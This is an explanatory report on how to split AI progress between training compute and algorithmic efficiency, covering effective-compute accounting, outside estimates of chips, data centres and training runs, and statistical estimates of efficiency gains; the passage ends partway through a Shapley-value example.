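# Telling hardware gains from algorithmic gains in AI progress: what monitors can measure and what developers could report

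## What it means to credit an AI gain to hardware or to algorithms

Modern AI systems are neural networks, large sets of numbers that a computer adjusts, example by example, until the network performs a task well. This process, called training, consists almost entirely of additions and multiplications. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the number of FLOP in its final training run. Training compute in the largest runs grew about 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, according to an OpenAI analysis that *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) took as its starting point.

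Over the same years, developers also learned to get more out of each operation through better network designs, training procedures and data. A new model may therefore beat last year's because its developer used more compute, used compute better, or both. Separating the two bears on three questions that public debate often treats as one, although answering one does not settle the next: how fast AI capability is growing, how much of that growth comes from better methods, and how much of the improvement in methods comes from AI systems doing research that people used to do, a shift known as AI R&D automation.

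### Putting numbers on methods and on capability

Better methods, unlike compute, have no natural unit of measurement. Hernandez and Brown therefore held performance fixed and measured how much less compute later methods needed to reach it. Their baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained most of a series of later designs and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the data and each pass took half as many operations. That factor of 44 is an algorithmic efficiency gain, which is how many times better methods or data reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance.

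The size of the gain credited to algorithms depends on the performance target. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a short blog essay, cites work on image classifiers in which the time it takes for compute requirements to halve varies about tenfold with the accuracy target. The gain also depends on the direction of comparison, because the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match a 2024 model may differ from the compute that 2024 methods save when they reproduce a 2020 model.

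The AlexNet study measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Frontier progress is how fast better methods raise the best capability reached so far, and the two rates can differ substantially. Hernandez and Brown suspected that the larger gains come before a capability first appears. They argued that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go program AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute, and that nobody observes such savings because the less efficient version is never run. One high recent estimate of catch-up progress appears in the title of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

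Capability needs a scale of its own. Researchers usually score models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but models soon reach the top of each one. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built theirs from 1,324 results, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with the equation

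score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the results together, so two models that never took the same test become comparable through the tests they share with others.

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and sets its arbitrary scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra highest, at 166. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and specialisation isn't visible in a single score. For example, several Claude models do better on a coding benchmark,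 and worse on one that uses images, than their overall scores predict.

### Effective compute

If better methods make each operation worth A times what it was worth at some reference date, a developer with C operations can do what would once have taken A × C. Researchers call the product effective compute:

E = A × C.

Hernandez and Brown described effective compute as the compute someone would need to scale up 2012 models to the capabilities of 2018 with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in compute by a 25-fold efficiency gain over those six years to get a 7.5-million-fold increase. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did the same for language models between 2014 and 2023, and found gains of about a million-fold from physical compute and 22,000-fold from methods,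 or 22 billion-fold in all. They caution that the 22,000 figure is extrapolated from a trend, and that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of that size directly.

Since A and C multiply, their logarithms add:

ln E = ln A + ln C.

This lets us calculate each factor's share of the gain. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x, roughly the rate in the 2024 paper. Effective compute then grows 15x a year. Compute's share is ln 5 / ln 15, or 1.61 / 2.71, which is 59%, and algorithms account for the other 41%. If efficiency instead grows 6x a year, the central estimate in the *Rosetta Stone* paper, effective compute grows 30x a year. Compute's share then falls to 1.61 / 3.40, or 47%, and algorithms account for 53%.

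The chips are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends only on the rate of algorithmic progress, which researchers know less well. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, 2026), Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. With compute still growing 5x a year, compute's share of the gain would fall from 70% at the low end of that range to 29% at the high end.

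In the *Rosetta Stone* data, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same amount of capability whatever the starting point. A 59% share of the logarithm would then also be a 59% share of the gain on the index, provided that the line stays straight and better methods shift it without changing its slope.

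### How much of compute is hardware

Training compute is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each chip, the utilisation (the fraction of that peak the run achieves), and the length of the run. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown for leading models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | What mainly raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | Spending |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.41x | Chip design |
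| Length of run | 1.53x | The developer's schedule |
| Utilisation | about 1.1x (22 models only) | Software engineering |

To separate better value from higher spending, we can regroup the first two rows, chip counts and speeds, into dollars spent and speed per dollar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that price-performance, the computing power a dollar buys, improves about 1.3x a year. The first two rows multiply to about 2.4x, which leaves about 1.8x a year for growth in spending. Leaving utilisation aside, better value in chips would then account for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute, higher spending for close to half, and longer runs for a third. These shares are rough because the two sources use different data.

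Strictly speaking, only price-performance is progress in hardware, but the usual convention counts all of C as hardware, including money and scheduling. For example, an engineer who rewrites low-level code so that chips sit idle less often has improved the software, yet the gain counts as compute because it raises utilisation. Hernandez and Brown excluded such gains from their factor of 44, along with savings from lower-precision arithmetic.

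Measuring progress in dollars combines gains from algorithms, hardware and other sources. Entrants in DawnBench, a public competition in cheap training, cut the cost of one image-recognition result from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Hernandez and Brown found that better designs reduced the FLOP needed for the same target only tenfold. Cheaper cloud services, newer chips and better utilisation also contributed to the fall in cost.

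The components also have different limits. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. Growth in C could then slow without any change in chips or budgets, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

### What the algorithms term sweeps up

Outsiders rarely observe the algorithmic contribution, so they estimate capability and compute and credit algorithms with whatever compute doesn't explain. Economists have done the same with national output since the 1950s, subtracting the contributions of labour and capital and calling the remainder productivity. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, notes that this remainder, which Moses Abramovitz called a "measure of our ignorance", mixes wanted items such as innovation with unwanted ones such as measurement error and omitted variables.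 The remainder credited to algorithms also mixes real gains with errors and omissions.

Data is probably the largest item that is not an algorithm in the ordinary sense. A model that learns from cleaner or better-chosen text needs less compute, and the method Ho and colleagues used in 2024 could not separate this gain from the gain due to better use of the same text. Ho now thinks better data may account for most of the measured gain, and he points to the billions OpenAI and Anthropic spend on data, including practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. He therefore prefers the term "software progress".

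Post-training is the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant or a system that reasons at length before it answers. The 2024 paper excludes it, while later work includes part of it, so two published values of A may not measure the same thing. A benchmark score also depends on the prompt, the tools and other software around the model, and inference compute, which is the compute used to run a trained model. If a developer improves any of these without changing training, the score rises, C stays the same, and the gain is counted in the residual.

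Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, causes a more awkward problem. DistilBERT, an early case that Ho cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. Anyone who counts only the student's compute sees an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, although training both models took 103% of the compute used for BERT alone. Ho and colleagues dropped distilled models from their 2025 estimate for this reason, but excluding them works only where the developer has disclosed the distillation.

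Errors in the compute figure carry over directly into A. Suppose that compute really grows 5x a year and efficiency 3x, but analysts miss part of a new cluster and record compute growth of 4x. They still see effective compute growing 15x, so they infer an efficiency gain of 3.75x and attribute 51% of the total gain to compute instead of 59%. A constant error, such as undercounting every model's compute by half, would cancel out of the growth rate. Errors that change over time do not cancel out, and they arise when a developer becomes more secretive. Benchmarks add another error when developers tune models to the tests, which raises measured capability faster than real capability.

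A developer could avoid much of this by repeating one standard training task at intervals and recording how much compute its current methods need to reach a fixed result. Such a reference training run measures A directly, but it requires access to the developer's unpublished methods.

### Accounting shares and causal shares

The 59% in the worked example is an accounting result based on how much each factor grew. It can't be used to forecast that 41% of progress would continue if compute stopped growing, because there are good reasons to doubt that A would have grown just as fast without C.

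Some innovations improve efficiency more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), which Ho cites as an example, compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The designs were the same in both measurements, and only the amount of compute differed. Because compute rises every year in the historical record, a single innovation like this looks like a steady flow of new ideas.

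The effect on the worked example can be large. Between those two points, a thirtyfold increase in compute raised the gain about fourfold, so A grew roughly as the 0.4 power of C. If that held generally, a fivefold increase in compute would by itself multiply A by 1.9, and freezing compute would reduce A's yearly growth from 3x to about 1.6x. Compute's accounting share would still be 59%, but a freeze would remove about 83% of the logarithmic growth. This is only an illustration, because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below the scale of commercial models.

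However, some evidence suggests that algorithmic gains do not depend entirely on scale. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence alone cannot explain. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports small experiments in which methods that do not rely on scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x. A freeze would therefore probably slow algorithmic gains without ending them.

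A full causal account also has to include how hardware and algorithms affect each other. Researchers need experiment compute, the compute they spend on tests rather than final training runs, to find out which ideas work, so a shortage of chips would also slow the discovery of better algorithms. Better algorithms, in turn, make chips more profitable, which gives developers a reason to buy more of them.

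### Why the split matters to governments

Because chips and electricity are physical, officials can count shipments, look at data centres and estimate power use without a developer's cooperation. Existing laws set their thresholds in FLOP partly because compute can be estimated in advance. A better training method is harder for officials to observe, since it may be a few hundred lines of code that never leave the company.

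A fixed compute threshold therefore becomes less effective over time. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 27 times less compute in three years, and at 6x a year, 216 times less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that monitors must either track a very large pool of compute from the start or keep enlarging it. Falling prices make the problem worse. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes falling training costs to both cheaper compute and better algorithms. At the rates above (1.3x and 3x a year), the cost of reaching a given capability would fall almost sixtyfold in three years.

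The harder case for a government is software-led acceleration, in which capability grows faster because of faster algorithmic gains rather than faster growth in training compute. Suppose efficiency growth in the worked example jumps from 3x to 9x a year while compute keeps growing 5x. Effective compute then grows 45x a year instead of 15x, which is 1.4 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. A developer could get the same result with the old methods by raising compute growth from 5x to 15x, and a capability index would steepen by the same amount in both cases. The extra compute would require a very visible quantity of chips and power. But an outsider might not notice the faster algorithmic gains until the developer released a model that did more than its compute could explain, and even then would not know whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

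## What outsiders can measure about chips, data centres and training compute

Epoch AI publishes much of the open data on AI hardware. Its analysts estimate how many chips companies have sold, how much power large data centres can supply, how much computing capacity each leading developer uses, and how much compute individual models took to train. The first three estimates are usually off by less than a factor of two. Training compute estimates for individual closed models can be off by a factor of ten or more, and anyone separating the effect of compute from that of algorithms needs these figures.

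### Chip sales and capital spending

Chipmakers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip database relies mostly on revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, the analysts take quarterly revenue from AI computing products, split it among chip models using executives' remarks to investors, and divide by an estimated price per chip. The results can be checked against a statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. The revenue method gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 7% above and 15% below his figures.

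There is less evidence on chips that cloud companies design for themselves, especially Amazon's Trainium. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. The counts cover delivered chips, some of which are not yet running. To add up different chip models, Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Peak speed leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for running AI models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x.

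Capital spending is a rougher guide because not all of it buys chips. AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. In Epoch AI's cost model, $12 billion of the $38 billion required for a gigawatt of computing equipment goes to land, buildings and utilities. Spending figures are more useful for judging whether growth can last. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter.

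### Satellite images and permits

Large AI data centres produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and work back to the electrical power of the computers inside, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains. Local permits give a second estimate, because backup diesel generators need air-quality approval and the applications often list their number and capacity. Company statements sometimes add a chip count.

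At OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates of each building's power from six such sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the analysts settled on 147. They expect 80% of their estimates of computing power capacity to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They made a larger error at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and their cooling model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, because they have no obvious fans outside, although each can house tens of thousands of chips.

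Converting power into computing capacity requires another assumption, because analysts usually infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. The database is also incomplete. In early December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval: 30% to 79%). The Federation of American Scientists says in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

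### The capacity of each developer

Developers rent much of their hardware, so a list of chip owners does not show how much each developer can use. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The conversion assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling.

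Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) checks this result against OpenAI's reported cloud spending. Dividing that spending by the going price of a chip-hour gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, which agrees well with the result. For the end of 2024, the spending method gives 506,000, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The figure of 1.4 gigawatts for its capacity comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million H100e, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.72 million. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider still, from 1.0 to 2.5 million,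 because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the laboratory, cloud customers and its other products.

### Growth rates

Most of the rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. The two rates for the largest data centre are calculated from Epoch AI's doubling times of seven months for computing capacity and ten months for power.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
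|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5x | since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5x | not stated |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | about 4x | 2023 to 2025 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3x | since August 2024 |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | 2.3x | since mid-2024 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5x | since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49x | since 2023 |

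The 5x figure has a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. It is slightly above the 4.4x a year that Epoch AI finds for AI models of all kinds since 2010, and twice the growth rate of chip sales, which slowed from about 6x a year in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant.

Training compute can outgrow chip sales for a while if runs get longer or if leading developers take a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, these developers still had room to increase their share. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) add up to 6.1 million H100e, while Nvidia alone had sold more than 13 million. Once the leading developers hold most of the stock, growth in their compute will depend more directly on how many chips the industry can make.

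Price-performance has improved by 1.49x a year, faster than the 1.3x used in the earlier breakdown of training compute. At that rate, better value in chips would account for about a quarter of a fivefold annual increase in compute. The gains were uneven. A dollar bought barely more computing power in mid-2024 than at the start of 2023, then about twice as much once Blackwell chips made up most new spending. Measuring only one of those periods would give a very different rate.

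The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. Computing capacity at individual sites has grown faster than power because newer chips perform more operations per watt.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide gives two main ways to work it out. The first counts operations:

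training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

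Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula requires the number in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with published specifications, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, so an analyst who entered the total would overestimate its compute 18-fold.

The second method multiplies the four hardware factors from the earlier breakdown: number of chips, peak speed, utilisation and duration. For example, 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP a second, running at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), deliver about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The same chips running at 30% utilisation for 60 days deliver half as much, about 1.6 × 10^26. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, since large runs typically achieve 30–50% utilisation. The total also depends on the arithmetic format, because an H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP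 a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. Someone who knew the exact number of H100s but had to guess the rest could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

Epoch AI counts operations when it can, because that avoids guessing utilisation. It labels an estimate "Confident" if the 90% error range is a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" if it is a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if it is a factor of 31. Its estimate for GPT-4 is "Speculative" because it depends on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the training run.

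Analysts can also estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing it with models that have similar scores and known compute. This works only if the model's methods are about as efficient as those of the comparison models. Because the estimate assumes this, it cannot serve as evidence of how efficient the model's methods are, and Epoch AI advises researchers to leave such estimates out of any study of benchmarks and compute.

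### The missing figures for 2026

Independent estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 are scarce and informal. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Outsiders cannot fill the gap by extrapolating the 5x trend, because they need independent estimates to check whether the newest models have kept to it.

PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, calling GPT-6 Astra the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells. The body of the article gives Huang's similar figure as a number of server racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, but its headline and Brockman both refer to GPUs. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so outsiders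 can't estimate its training compute by counting operations.

The hardware method gives a rough range. Huang identified the chips as Blackwells, and each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A cluster of 100,000 would deliver about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation, or 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 60 days with 16-bit arithmetic and 30% utilisation. Nobody has published the training duration, so the true figure could lie outside this range. Even the fourfold difference within the range equals about ten months of growth at 5x a year, so the disclosure is not enough to tell whether Astra was on trend.

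A commenter on the forum post *My picture of the present in AI* suggested about 10^27 FLOP of training compute for Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model known as Spud. The commenter assumed 300 megawatts of chips, three months of training, 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic. Other readers disputed related guesses about the size of OpenAI's models and the number format. The calculation is sound, but it shows only what a developer with that much hardware could have done. A second forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for what it calls "probably Mythos 5", but this estimate is no more reliable.

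Developers occasionally narrow the range themselves. Willison (2025) posted a note in which Anthropic told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A statement like this gives an upper limit on training compute, which is enough to place a model below a legal threshold but not to calculate how efficiently it was trained.

### Why use is harder to see than hardware

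Outsiders can count chips but have almost no evidence of what the chips are computing. The same cluster can train a model, run experiments or serve customers, and its operator can switch between these without altering the building. Outsiders may not even know who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* page says that the large cloud companies rent chips to outside developers while also using them for their own laboratories and products. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for instance, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

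A developer's total capacity therefore sets only a very loose upper limit on the compute used in any one run. At 40% utilisation, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 4 × 10^28 8-bit operations in a year, more than 25 times the higher figure for Astra. Final runs can also shrink while a developer's total compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, the final run for GPT-5 was the smaller of the two, but its development as a whole, including experiments, probably took more. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

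Outsiders could probably tell from hardware data that a developer had tripled its computing capacity in a year, but they could easily miss one that moved existing chips into training. Another 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would double the compute of a run like Astra's, yet that is only about 15% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If OpenAI took those GPUs from serving customers or running experiments, chip sales and satellite images would show no change, and outsiders could mistake the resulting improvement for better algorithms.

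## Estimates from the records of published models

The oldest way to measure algorithmic gains uses the records of published models. Analysts collect models with known dates, training compute and test scores, and estimate how the compute needed for a given score fell over time. For years most researchers published their training compute, or enough detail for others to calculate it, but developers of closed models now keep it secret.

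An early survey, Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), covered fields such as game playing and logic problems and found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For chess and Go, Grace estimated what faster hardware alone would have achieved and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. According to Hernandez and Brown, she considered her figures optimistic, partly because problems with good measures of progress are likely to improve faster than others.

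### Early estimates from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. The compute needed to match the higher accuracy of ResNet-50, a later design, halved every 17 months. Machine translation improved much faster. After three years, the transformer could match an earlier system with 61 times less compute, a halving every six months.

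Small choices about training changed the AlexNet result considerably. If the original AlexNet had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, it would have reached nearly the same accuracy (78.8% instead of 79.1%), and the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how much a network changes at each step, which often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs two- to fourfold without meaningfully changing their final accuracy.

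Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, replaced the single accuracy target with a statistical model of about 100 published image classifiers. In their model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data, which both grow with the amounts a developer uses and with the calendar year. A year of better methods added 0.159 to their measure of effective compute, while multiplying real compute by 2.7 added 0.154. Better methods therefore had the same effect as doubling compute about every eight months. Refitting the model to resampled data gave an average of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

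They gave two reasons why their estimated halving time was shorter than 16 months. The first was that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Early designs could reach it with modest compute but might need almost unlimited compute to match the best recent models. In their estimates, the compute needed for 60% accuracy halved every 7.7 months, and the compute needed for 88% halved every 20 days. But AlexNet's accuracy on this measure is about 63%, so an easy target does not explain a halving time as long as 16 months. The second reason was that old designs improve when researchers rebuild them with modern software, which makes later progress look smaller. Hernandez and Brown suspected something similar, since their version of AlexNet probably started training from better initial values than the original. The two estimates may also differ by chance, as 16 months is well within the interval from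 4 to 25 months.

Analysts can avoid choosing a single target by using a statistical model that averages over many. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that this requires much more data and an assumed equation for how performance improves with scale, and that the equation is unlikely to be exactly right.

### The estimate for language models

Ho and colleagues took the same approach to language models published between 2012 and 2023. From about 200 papers they gathered more than 400 models with scores on three standard collections of text (WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank). They also evaluated 25 models themselves. About 230 models had all the details needed for the analysis, and the researchers kept at most three from any one paper so that a few large studies would not dominate.

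The scores measure how well a model predicts the next word or word fragment. Researchers usually report perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss, L, and lower is better. Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and its training data:

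L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. The term with N is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those losses shrink as N and D grow.

To include better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective parameters and effective data, which grow over time even if the real quantities stay fixed:

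N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)).

Here Y is the publication date, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 / (a + b) years.

The value of b is the yearly fall in the data term, 0.038, divided by the exponent β, 0.030. This gives 1.27, which means that better methods made a given amount of data worth about 3.5 times as much each year. The same calculation for parameters gives a value of a close to zero. Required compute would then halve every 6.6 months, close to the published median of 6.1 months for this equation. Because β is so small, raising it by just 0.030, to 0.060, would roughly double the halving time.

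When Ho and colleagues resampled their data, a higher value of one rate usually came with a lower value of the other, and neither was statistically significant on its own. Only the combined rate was reasonably stable. The near-zero value of *a* therefore does not show that researchers failed to find better network designs.

### How the data separate methods from scale

Analysts can estimate the effect of better methods by comparing models of the same size from different years, and the effect of scale by comparing models of different sizes from the same year. If all models in a given year were the same size, and that size grew steadily, analysts could not separate the two effects statistically. Real models vary in size within a year, but the largest tend to be recent, so relatively few comparisons are informative.

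In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a forum discussion of the image-recognition work, one of the analysts wrote that models with unusual amounts of compute or data for their year would help a lot. Training such models now would not fully solve the problem, because methods that work well in large models often do worse than older ones in small models, and researchers have little reason to make new methods efficient at small scale.

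Ho and colleagues tried 15 versions of their equation, each with six strengths of a penalty that discourages extreme values, for about 90 combinations. They compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, fitting an equation to every model but one, predicting the missing model's score, and repeating this for each model in turn. Their preferred equation has separate values of A and B for each text collection, but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It explained about 91% of the variation in the scores left out of the fitting. Another version predicted slightly better, but it was more complicated and gave a different rate of progress for each collection.

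An equation can predict scores well in cross-validation and still divide credit wrongly between methods and scale. Equations in which better methods change the exponents, so that efficiency gains depend on scale, did almost as well as the preferred one. The records therefore cannot clearly show whether progress came from a steady flow of new methods or from a few scale-dependent innovations. Later experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found much smaller total gains at small scale.

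Ho and colleagues estimated that required compute halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of 2.8x a year. They also tried the simpler method of following a single score over time. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months, and that needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. Both rates are slower than the main estimate, but they come from only a handful of models.

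Other reasonable choices had a larger effect. The preferred equation counts each piece of training text once, even if the model trains on it many times. Counting every pass cuts the median halving time from 6.1 months to 3.0. Also assuming a single pass wherever a paper does not give the number lowers the median to 1.7 months and widens the interval so much that the estimate is no longer statistically significant. Ho and colleagues preferred to count text once because repeated passes help less and less, and some papers report hundreds of them.

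Changes in testing can also look like progress. Switching from whole words to word fragments can reduce perplexity by about 30% in an otherwise unchanged model, which could look like three years of algorithmic progress at about 10% a year. Ho and colleagues think this may exaggerate the improvement around 2018, but they doubt that such changes could produce a 10% gain every year.

They also tested whether progress had sped up by letting the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year. Only a split at 2017 showed a pronounced difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speedup, but said they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

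### Why the published intervals differ

Epoch AI's post about the paper gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Both give a central estimate of about eight months. The published interval is wider, although a lower confidence level should normally make an interval narrower.

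The main reason is that the two intervals cover different kinds of uncertainty. The interval in the post comes from the preferred equation alone, so it leaves out uncertainty about which equation is right. The NeurIPS interval combines the results of many equations. The first version of the paper, from March 2024, also had a combined estimate, but Ho and colleagues did not use it for their headline interval.

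| Estimate of the halving time | First version, median and 95% interval | NeurIPS version, median and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 months (4.5 to 14.3) | 6.1 months (2.4 to 14.8) |
| Several equations combined | 7.8 months (1.5 to 17.6) | 7.5 months (0.9 to 24.6) |

The intervals also widened between versions when compared like for like. Ho and colleagues corrected errors in their data and changed how they combined equations. They first pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty, several of which could be nearly identical. For the NeurIPS version, they chose the best penalty for each equation and pooled across equations, which better represents how much the equations' estimates differ.

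The wider interval better reflects how much we can learn from the records. It corresponds to efficiency gains of 1.5x to 64x a year, although Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end. They estimate that physical compute doubled about every six months over this period. On the logarithmic accounting used earlier, algorithms would then have contributed between 21% and 75% of the growth in effective compute, so it remains unclear whether compute or algorithms contributed more.

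### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Efficiency rates do not directly show how much of a given improvement in scores came from better methods. If a new model has both more compute and better methods, the credit each receives can depend on which one the analyst considers first. Erdil and Besiroglu, and later Ho and colleagues, handled this with Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order.

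Suppose an old model has an error rate of 40% on a test and a new one has 15%. Suppose also that the old methods with the new compute would have an error rate of 20%, and the new methods with the old compute would have 30%.

| Order of the changes | Credit to compute | Credit to methods |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then methods | 40 − 20 = 20 points | 20 − 15 = 5 points |
| Methods, then compute | 30 − 15 = 15 points | 40 − 30 = 10 points |
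| Average | 17.5 points (70%) | 7.5 points (30%) |

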